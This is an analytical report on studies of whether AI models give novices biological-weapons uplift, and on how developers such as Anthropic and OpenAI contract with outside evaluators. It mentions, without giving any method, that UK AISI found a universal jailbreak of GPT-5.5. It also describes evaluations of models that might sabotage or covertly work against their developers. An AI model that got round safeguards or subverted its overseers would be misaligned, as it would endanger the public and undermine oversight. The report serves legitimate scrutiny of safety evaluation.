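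The last group covers how the company gets from scores to a verdict, the step where it has the most discretion. The developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence, state what findings would have disproved it, and say whether it registered those conditions in advance. It should predict how its models will perform in the near future so that readers can check its judgement later. It should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them. A verdict that staff reached in two days before a launch, over a staff biologist's objections, deserves less trust than the same verdict after a month of review.

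McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details could help an attacker, the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Anthropic already shares its complete assessments with outside testing partners. Readers would learn much more from a partner's published statement on the rubric for the planning trial than from knowing only that someone had seen the rubric.

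The system cards that researchers scored in 2025 fell well short of the STREAM standard, but even full marks would not guarantee good evidence. STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a weak benchmark. Its checklist has no item on who paid the graders or what other work they do for the company, although medical journals have long asked for such information. It also has no item for listing every test the developer ran, so a company could follow the checklist closely for three tests with reassuring results and leave out a fourth whose results were not reassuring.

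## Studies run by outside researchers and government laboratories

In 2025, outside researchers at Active Site ran what is still the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift, with some funding from the AI developers' industry body. Their results, published in February 2026, showed no significant difference between novices with AI models and novices without them. That same month, the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio reported a large difference on computer-based tasks. Government laboratories have run smaller studies, including one that used models supplied by OpenAI.

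### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no experience of laboratory biology. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. They worked 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

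Staff set the goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to find their own methods and pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Of the 153 participants, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters.

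The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
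| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is fragile. If two more people with models had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18.

The team had not expected the tasks to be so hard. It chose the sample size after pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. Because the actual success rates were much lower, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling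 from 6.6%.

The result surprised many experts, and some lowered their estimates of the risk, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR. They had good reason to lower their estimates of how often a novice with a model would succeed, since the rate was 5.2%, far below the forecast of 27%. This suggests that the tasks are hard. The trial is weaker evidence that the models are unhelpful, because its 95% interval for how much they multiply the success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 implied by the forecast.

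The team's estimate that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 comes from a later analysis that combined all five tasks. The analysis used a Bayesian method, which gives a probability for each possible size of the effect, and assumed that the tasks were similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that models helped at all was about 86%.

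That estimate depends on how similar the tasks are. Most of the information comes from the two tasks that most people managed, but the models had particular trouble assembling DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez and colleagues later found the same problem in the transcripts.

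Inexperience with AI may also have held people back. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before the trial, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though doing so could have helped them troubleshoot an experiment. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial therefore estimates how much mid-2025 models helped people with little practice using them, and a determined attacker could spend much longer learning to use them.

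### How the team guarded against bias

An independent statistician assigned people to groups using public random numbers from the US standards agency NIST. The team had registered in advance the exact times the numbers would come from, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups were convenient.

Two coordinators, who had no part in designing the study or analysing the data, collected and mixed the samples for blind marking. The statisticians wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group, and the team has published it.

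Dropouts can also distort a trial if more people leave one group than the other. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the model group. The main analysis counted them all as failures. The secondary analysis included only regular attenders, and a committee of three outsiders decided who qualified, also without knowing which group each participant was in.

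Some people in the internet group could have used AI secretly, which would have made the groups more alike. The team blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

None of these protections covers earlier decisions, such as which tasks to set and how much time to allow. The eight-week limit, for example, may have contributed to the low completion rates.

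### Changes before unblinding

Hong and colleagues changed three of their standards before they learned which group had done better:

1. On the second day, they added an easier standard for measuring liquids, because too few people were passing and the task was holding up the others.
2. They cut the amount of DNA required to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplied kits couldn't produce more. Nobody had submitted a sample yet.
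3. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received so little starting material. They set the new mark to match what their own staff could achieve.

The third change is the most open to suspicion. But all three made it easier to pass in both groups, and more passes generally give a trial more statistical power, so a sponsor hoping for a null result would have preferred the stricter standards.

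The team also replaced the statistical test it had registered, a z-test, with Fisher's exact test. The z-test compares two success rates using an approximation that works badly when very few people succeed, and Fisher's test doesn't need that approximation. The change was reasonable for the main outcome, which had nine successes, and the main result was far from significant under either test.

The switch from the z-test to Fisher's test may have mattered for growing cells, where 95 people succeeded and the z-test would have worked well. Fisher's test gives a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while the simplest version of the z-test gives about 0.04. Under the original plan, the team might have reported that models significantly improved one laboratory skill. It can't have switched tests to avoid that result, because it didn't yet know which group had done better. The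 finding would have been weak evidence anyway, since the team tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

Both tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only whether models helped. Such tests detect a benefit more easily than the more common two-sided tests, so this choice went against the developers' interest.

### The trial's ties to developers

Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, held two of the ten seats on the advisory board that authorised publication. The board also advised on the trial's design and considered whether the paper could help an attacker.

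A trial on skills relevant to weapons needs some review of this kind, but a funder's representative doesn't need a vote in it. Two members out of ten can't win a majority vote, but one could block publication if the board had to be unanimous. Registration limits this danger, because outsiders knew the trial existed and could have asked about the results. The board approved this paper, but the paper's main finding suited the developers, so the approval doesn't show how the board would have treated an alarming one.

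The paper's acknowledgements list 15 people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon who helped with design and operations. The first three companies supplied the models, so the team had to work with them to some extent. Participants didn't use any models from Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, so the need for model access doesn't explain why those companies were involved.

Advice from company staff could have affected the choice of tasks or the time limit, and the published account doesn't separate their suggestions from the team's own ideas. But it is unlikely that anyone deliberately made the trial so hard that it couldn't detect uplift, because they would have had to foresee a problem that the pilot tests, the outside experts and the forecasters all missed.

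The competing-interests section reads in full, "The authors do not declare any competing interests." The team disclosed its funding in the acknowledgements and the board seats in the methods section, but the statement is too narrow by the standards of medical journals. Righetti works for METR, which accepts free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Active Site wants to repeat the trial and has invited funders to get in touch. Neither fact suggests that the result is wrong, but someone compiling a review of uplift studies could copy the declaration and list the trial as having no conflicts.

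Some researchers also worked on more than one of these studies. Jasper Götting of SecureBio sat on the trial committee that decided who had attended regularly, and he co-wrote the Scale AI study. Scale AI helped with the trial's operations. Two of the trial's authors worked on the interview study by Paskov and colleagues. These connections don't all favour the developers, since some of the people behind the more alarming study helped with the more reassuring one. But they make the studies less independent of each other than their separate organisations suggest.

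The team's discretionary choices in the analysis mostly made uplift easier to see. Both the combined analysis and the step-by-step analysis of partial progress made the models look more helpful than the main outcome did. A team trying to please the developers could have stopped at the main outcome. The abstract is a partial exception, because its conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is a little stronger than the data support when the interval extends to 2.62.

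### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people in two groups. Ten people, most without a science background, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems. Most of them did only one problem, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

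Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest task. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, still had safeguards and sometimes refused to answer.

People with models did better than people without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, people with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people without them and 22.2% for expert virologists. On the eighth set, a long virology design problem, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, so the models had less to add.

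The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large effect, but the smaller figure is the one comparable with the Active Site trial, which used ratios of success rates.

Several features of the study limit how far its result applies to other novices. The same ten people gave all of the roughly 390 answers on six of the eight sets of tasks, which provides plenty of data on the questions but little on how people differ. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them before, so they may have got more out of the models than ordinary novices would. The ten people also alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, which protects less well against bias than random assignment.

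The study could also understate what a more skilled user would achieve. On most tasks, the best model working alone beat the people using models, who would often have done better by copying its answer.

The least reliable finding concerns safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting dangerous information. The researchers used language models to analyse what participants had written, rather than asking them about safeguards directly, and counted everyone who gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Someone who never triggered a refusal, or didn't mention one, would count as having had no difficulty. The percentages in this part of the paper also fit a total of 77, although the study had only 57 participants. The researchers may have counted people who did several kinds of task more than once.

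The paper concludes that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. This claim goes further beyond the data than anything in the Active Site abstract, and it errs on the side of alarm.

Scale AI sells training data and testing services to AI developers. The paper's acknowledgements list people at Scale AI and SecureBio but no outside funder. SecureBio helped create some of the tests in the study and licenses its tests to developers. Both organisations could benefit if people believed models needed more testing, although Scale AI also had a reason not to upset its customers. These interests probably had little effect on the scores, since most questions had fixed correct answers. They could have had more influence on the choice of tests and the wording of the conclusions.

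Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, the paper's first author, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. He joined about four months after publishing a result that was unwelcome to OpenAI, so the move is poor evidence that he tried to please the company. His move does show that researchers who test a developer's models may later work for that developer, which could make some reluctant to criticise a possible employer.

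### Why the two studies disagree

The study with industry funding found little uplift, while the study without a declared industry funder found a lot. But Anthropic's own trials also differed: its planning trial found large uplift, and its small laboratory trial found no sign of any. Anthropic paid for both, so its interest can't easily explain why those results differed.

The type of task is a better explanation. A correct answer from a model is all someone needs on a written test, but in the laboratory they still have to carry out the procedure by hand, notice mistakes and keep the cells alive for weeks. A wrong answer also sets the person back further there, because they may not discover it for several days.

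Studies other than the laboratory trial also matter, because an attacker might have practical skills but need help with planning, or might recruit someone who already knows how to do the work. In an interview with Paskov and colleagues, one researcher warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The Active Site trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and models might help with both.

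### RAND and Los Alamos

In 2024 RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, ran an exercise in which participants planned biological attacks. It took no money from AI developers for the exercise. RAND found no significant uplift, and OpenAI found the same in its study of GPT-4 at about the same time. The agreement is some evidence that OpenAI's result was not simply due to its financial interest, but both studies were small and the models are now very old. Hindustan Times reported that in December 2025 two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with the hardest stage of assembling one virus's genetic material.

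In a pilot study, the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten of its own employees, none of whom had laboratory experience, to make harmless bacteria produce a form of insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues describe the study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

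On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 and one of the five without it completed all the steps. If o1 made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had completed the steps. A laboratory test then confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without.

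The study was unlikely to produce a clearer result. With five people in each group, one group would need at least four more successes than the other for a one-sided test to reach significance. Scientists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. The results are "consistent with" uplift, as the team says, but also with no uplift.

The laboratory paid for the study from its own research programme, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical help. The team thanks two OpenAI employees, one of whom, Tejal Patwardhan, was the lead author of OpenAI's own GPT-4 study. When the two organisations announced their collaboration, they said that OpenAI's safety policy would guide the evaluation, according to R&D World. OpenAI therefore had a part in the design even though public money funded the study. Romero-Severson and colleagues disclosed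 OpenAI's role more clearly than the Active Site team did, by listing the free access to its models in their conflict-of-interest statement.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should stop testing for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed observation of how people use the models. In their own early sessions, for example, this kind of observation revealed that a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

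The team's reason for putting significance aside, that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies, is doubtful. Developers need that answer to decide whether to add safeguards before releasing a model. Observation alone would also give a company more freedom to emphasise the details it liked. More practically, the team suggests that several organisations could run larger studies together, find out where models help most, and turn those points into quick tests for new models.

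### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. With AI models, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute checked in a laboratory whether the instructions were feasible, a stricter test than having experts read them.

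As in the Scale AI study, the size of the effect is uncertain because "almost five times as likely" could refer to success rates or to odds. If 20% of people succeeded without a model, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that to about 56%, or 2.8 times as many, while a fivefold increase in the success rate would mean that everyone succeeded.

The institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts in troubleshooting experiments. The first finding measures uplift only if the institute also reports how people did without a model. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet group learned to grow human cells, a task the team had expected them to find much harder. Hong and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies, including the institute's, as small, short or both.

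The institute's findings are useful evidence on conflicts of interest because they are alarming even though the government has an interest in attracting AI companies. But the findings about hard laboratory tasks come from internal studies, so outsiders can't examine their methods as closely as those of the Active Site trial.

### Comparing the studies by funder

The table lists these studies and the main ones that developers ran themselves. "Written" means people produced answers, plans or code, and "laboratory" means they did the physical work.

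| Operator | Funder | Model access | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | Its own model | 100 | Written: research questions | Small gains, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Non-industry money | Unnamed models | 45 | Written: attack plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic | Its own model | 8 | Laboratory: basic procedures | No sign of uplift |
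| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | Its own models | 8 to 10 per group | Written: plans to acquire a weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Los Alamos, 2025 (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | US government laboratory | OpenAI | 10 | Laboratory: protein from bacteria | 3 of 5 against 2 of 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 (Transformer) | UK government | Unclear | Small or short | Written: instructions, checked in a laboratory | Almost 5 times as likely to be workable |
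| Active Site, 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | Frontier Model Forum and two charitable funders | Three developers, filters off | 153 | Laboratory: three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; about 1.4 times on a typical task |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | No outside funder named | Shared platform, safeguards on | 57 | Written: biology questions and coding | Accuracy about 3.4 times as high |

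Developers or their industry body wholly or partly funded four of the eight studies. Three of those four found no clear uplift, as did two of the other four. If funding had no effect on results, a gap at least this large would appear by chance half the time. With four studies in each group, the difference would be statistically significant only if every study in one group found clear uplift and none in the other did.

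The comparison also depends on how to classify Scale AI, which is not a developer in the usual sense but earns money from developers. If its study counts as industry-funded, three of the five industry studies found no clear uplift, compared with two of the other three studies. Moving its study to the other group reverses the direction of the difference.

The results correspond much more closely to the type of task and the age of the models than to the funder. All three studies of written tasks with 2025 models found large uplift, whether a developer, a government or a data company funded them. Both studies of written tasks from 2024 found no significant uplift, and none of the three laboratory studies found a clear effect. This pattern is easy to see in hindsight and, with so few studies, could be partly luck. But it means a simple comparison of funders would mostly measure differences in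 what they chose to test and when.

A sponsor effect could still exist. Developers might choose tasks on which they expect little uplift, or have unpublished studies with worse results. Only six of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were mainly about biology, so even one or two unpublished biology studies could change the balance in the table.

Researchers could test for a sponsor effect more directly by running the same trial with different funders, as rival companies and independent groups have done with the same pairs of drugs. Nobody has done this for biological uplift. Active Site's plan and analysis code are public, so a government laboratory could repeat its trial without industry money. The laboratory would have to use the same models, because newer ones might change the result regardless of who paid. It would therefore need the developers to keep the 2025 versions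 available with the filters off.

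## Access, publication rights and ties between developers and evaluators

Any outside evaluator that needs unreleased models or internal records must reach an agreement with the developer, as would a laboratory that wanted to repeat the Active Site trial. Anthropic and OpenAI announced new agreements with outside evaluators in October and November 2026. The evaluators with the most freedom study risks other than biological ones, mainly models that act against their developers' intentions. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological risk, has narrower access and still needs the company's permission to publish.

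### What a contract controls

The contract between a developer and its evaluators determines what the evaluators may see, who sets the questions, who can publish, what the developer may redact and how easily the developer can end the arrangement. Terms that restrict the evaluators on any one of these points can spoil an otherwise good evaluation.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not confirm this because it was unable to test the final version properly. SecureBio had better access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It also found a serious flaw, but OpenAI supplied the corrected model for a second test, so SecureBio could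 confirm the repair.

Control over which questions are studied matters most when the developer has left something out. An evaluator who reviews a company's risk report can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and might object, for example, that a planning trial had only nine people per group. But to find out how novices would do in a laboratory, the evaluator would need access to the model and money for a new trial.

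Some developers also insist on approving what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Lawyers can reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. METR disclosed the condition at the top of its summary, so readers could take it into account. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express, describes a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, it can use such a clause to block publication.

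A developer's veto over publication does less damage if the public knows that the evaluation took place. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments, of which 30 are alarming. Developers block half of the alarming reports, and seven reassuring ones go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as staff leaving. Readers then see 78 reports, of which 15 (19%) are alarming. If developers had to announce every assessment when it began, readers would also know that 22 reports were missing. A missing report would be a warning sign, because 15 of the 22 (68%) are alarming.

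Developers have legitimate reasons for some restrictions. Evaluators embedded in a company learn things that its rivals would like to know. Details of how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Evaluators may also attract hackers. METR's *Updates*, a list of its announcements, records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

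Some precautions would make the evaluation worse. The companies have discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators at work, according to The Indian Express. An employee who thought managers had ignored a worrying biology result would be unlikely to tell an evaluator about it in front of a company observer.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications.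 OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

On 15 October Anthropic described its new arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. The top tier adds access close to that of employees, with similar publication rights.

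METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

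Excluding customer data could seriously limit a biology evaluator with the same terms, because records of real conversations can show whether, and how often, people are getting around the filters. When Anthropic disclosed that 133 million contractor exchanges had run without its bioweapon filters, outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what was in them. Customers' privacy is a good reason not to hand over the conversations, but an evaluator could still check how Anthropic searched them and see the totals.

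### Why the biology evaluator has fewer rights

Reuters and UA.News both place SecureBio in the lowest tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

SecureBio's future access depends on what Anthropic thinks of the review. Anthropic may judge the review only on its accuracy and its care with secrets, but a reviewer who hopes for better terms still has a reason to soften a borderline criticism, and readers cannot tell whether that happened. Anthropic could remove this incentive by promising the better terms in advance, on conditions unrelated to the findings, such as following a security policy.

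The approval requirement also conflicts with SecureBio's practice. In its published principles, SecureBio says that when public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Under the lowest tier, it can do this only if Anthropic agrees.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and established a working relationship. Biology reports do need some checking before publication because they could contain details that would help an attacker, but Anthropic has not given this as the reason for its restrictions. SecureBio already reviews its own work for such details, and says it may modify or refuse an evaluation if the protections against misuse are inadequate.

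The middle tier would suit SecureBio's work well. Anthropic could still remove hazardous details, but it couldn't block the report, and SecureBio could tell readers if it thought a redaction was unjustified. SecureBio wouldn't need an office at Anthropic or access to everything METR can see.

### What METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. None of the reviews is about biology, but they are the best evidence of how agreements between developers and evaluators work in practice.

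The first, published in October 2025, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR non-public internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR also drew on its own earlier measurements of how well Claude models handle long software tasks. The rest of the private evidence came from Anthropic, so METR could more easily find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than discover what the company had left out.

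In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and later sent a revised version, which METR also reviewed. METR published both reviews and explained how they differed. This is a useful safeguard, because a company can otherwise fix the faults a reviewer finds in a draft and publish the improved text without readers learning about them.

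METR's next review was much more critical. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risks of models that automate AI research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion, even with the company's planned changes. Anthropic cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR considered it weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Some of Anthropic's evidence was not public, and METR did not review whether the company was right to withhold it.

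By November METR was investigating Anthropic's research for itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up that research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

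When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, press reports described the redactions as narrowly defined, but information that "could accelerate other AI developers" might include most of what an evaluator learns inside a company. The redactions left METR's conclusions intact, but outsiders who disagreed with them had little evidence to examine. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

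The assessment still gave the public new information. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

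A similar gap between public and private statements could matter in biology. In the Opus 4 planning trial, Anthropic published both the uplift ratio of 2.53 and the limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. Had it written only that uplift was below the limit, the statement would have been true, but readers wouldn't have known how close the result was. An evaluator who had seen the figures could have told them, provided its contract allowed it.

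Redaction rules for biology reports should distinguish between details of how a model helped novices, which could be dangerous to publish, and the number of participants and their success rates, which are not. If a developer removes those figures as well, readers can't tell whether a reassuring verdict comes from a trial of 150 people or eight. Evaluators could label each redaction as protecting either public safety or commercial secrets, and a government institute could check the labels against the original text to confirm they are accurate.

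### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their work concerns alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards around the models. As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assessments covers biological uplift.

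Apollo has the most detailed published terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

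Apollo faces tighter limits on publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake or rumour published as fact. But if an employee says that a manager cancelled a test after seeing early results, and no document records this, OpenAI can keep the allegation out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

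METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

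Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. An engineer hired to fix a model can do valuable safety work, but their report shouldn't be treated as an independent assessment.

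The table compares the published terms of the main agreements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of employees | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
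| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may seek redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Records and versions of the model from that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information as standard |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | OpenAI redacts confidential information as standard |
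| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Critics objected most strongly to OpenAI's control over whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said outside researchers need to talk to employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

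OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI voluntarily commissioned valuable work from credible partners, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones is more critical, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions described in the article also appear in the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

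### Comparing the contracts with proposed standards

OpenAI also defended its terms by saying that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. The industry has not agreed on one, but several groups have made proposals that would address many of these issues. One is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Bak-Coleman criticised for asking about evaluators' current jobs with a developer but not recent or future ones.

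*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes stricter rules on personal interests. Lead auditors would hold no equity in the companies they audit, auditors' interests would be listed in public registers, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to observe cooling-off periods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would also require that evaluators have full editorial control and no significant commercial ties.

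Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own part of the company they evaluate, which meets the rule on equity. It also says they shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Operational dependence is harder to avoid in practice, because METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops. Without the offices and laptops, METR couldn't do the assessment, but it would keep its other work and its funding.

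Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture fits the proposed rules less well. Accenture's AI business is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not be financially dependent, but it has a significant commercial tie and might evaluate safeguards that it helped to build.

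With public registers, evaluators would have to disclose more than they do by default. METR's policy sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and METR (2026) lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects covered. An evaluator may need to keep early access to an unreleased model confidential, but secrecy about a financial or personal interest mainly protects the evaluator. A register would separate these cases by specifying which interests must always be public.

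Cooling-off periods would address the problem AEF-1 misses. For example, a mandatory wait before Chen Bo Calvin Zhang's move to OpenAI would have made it easier to rule out any link with his uplift results. Developers have discussed a different restriction, which would protect trade secrets by stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could also make evaluators more dependent on a single developer, since a specialist who lost one placement would have no other.

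Companies can receive offers too. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible takeover creates a much larger financial interest than most job offers do. A disclosure form that covered only current employment wouldn't reveal it.

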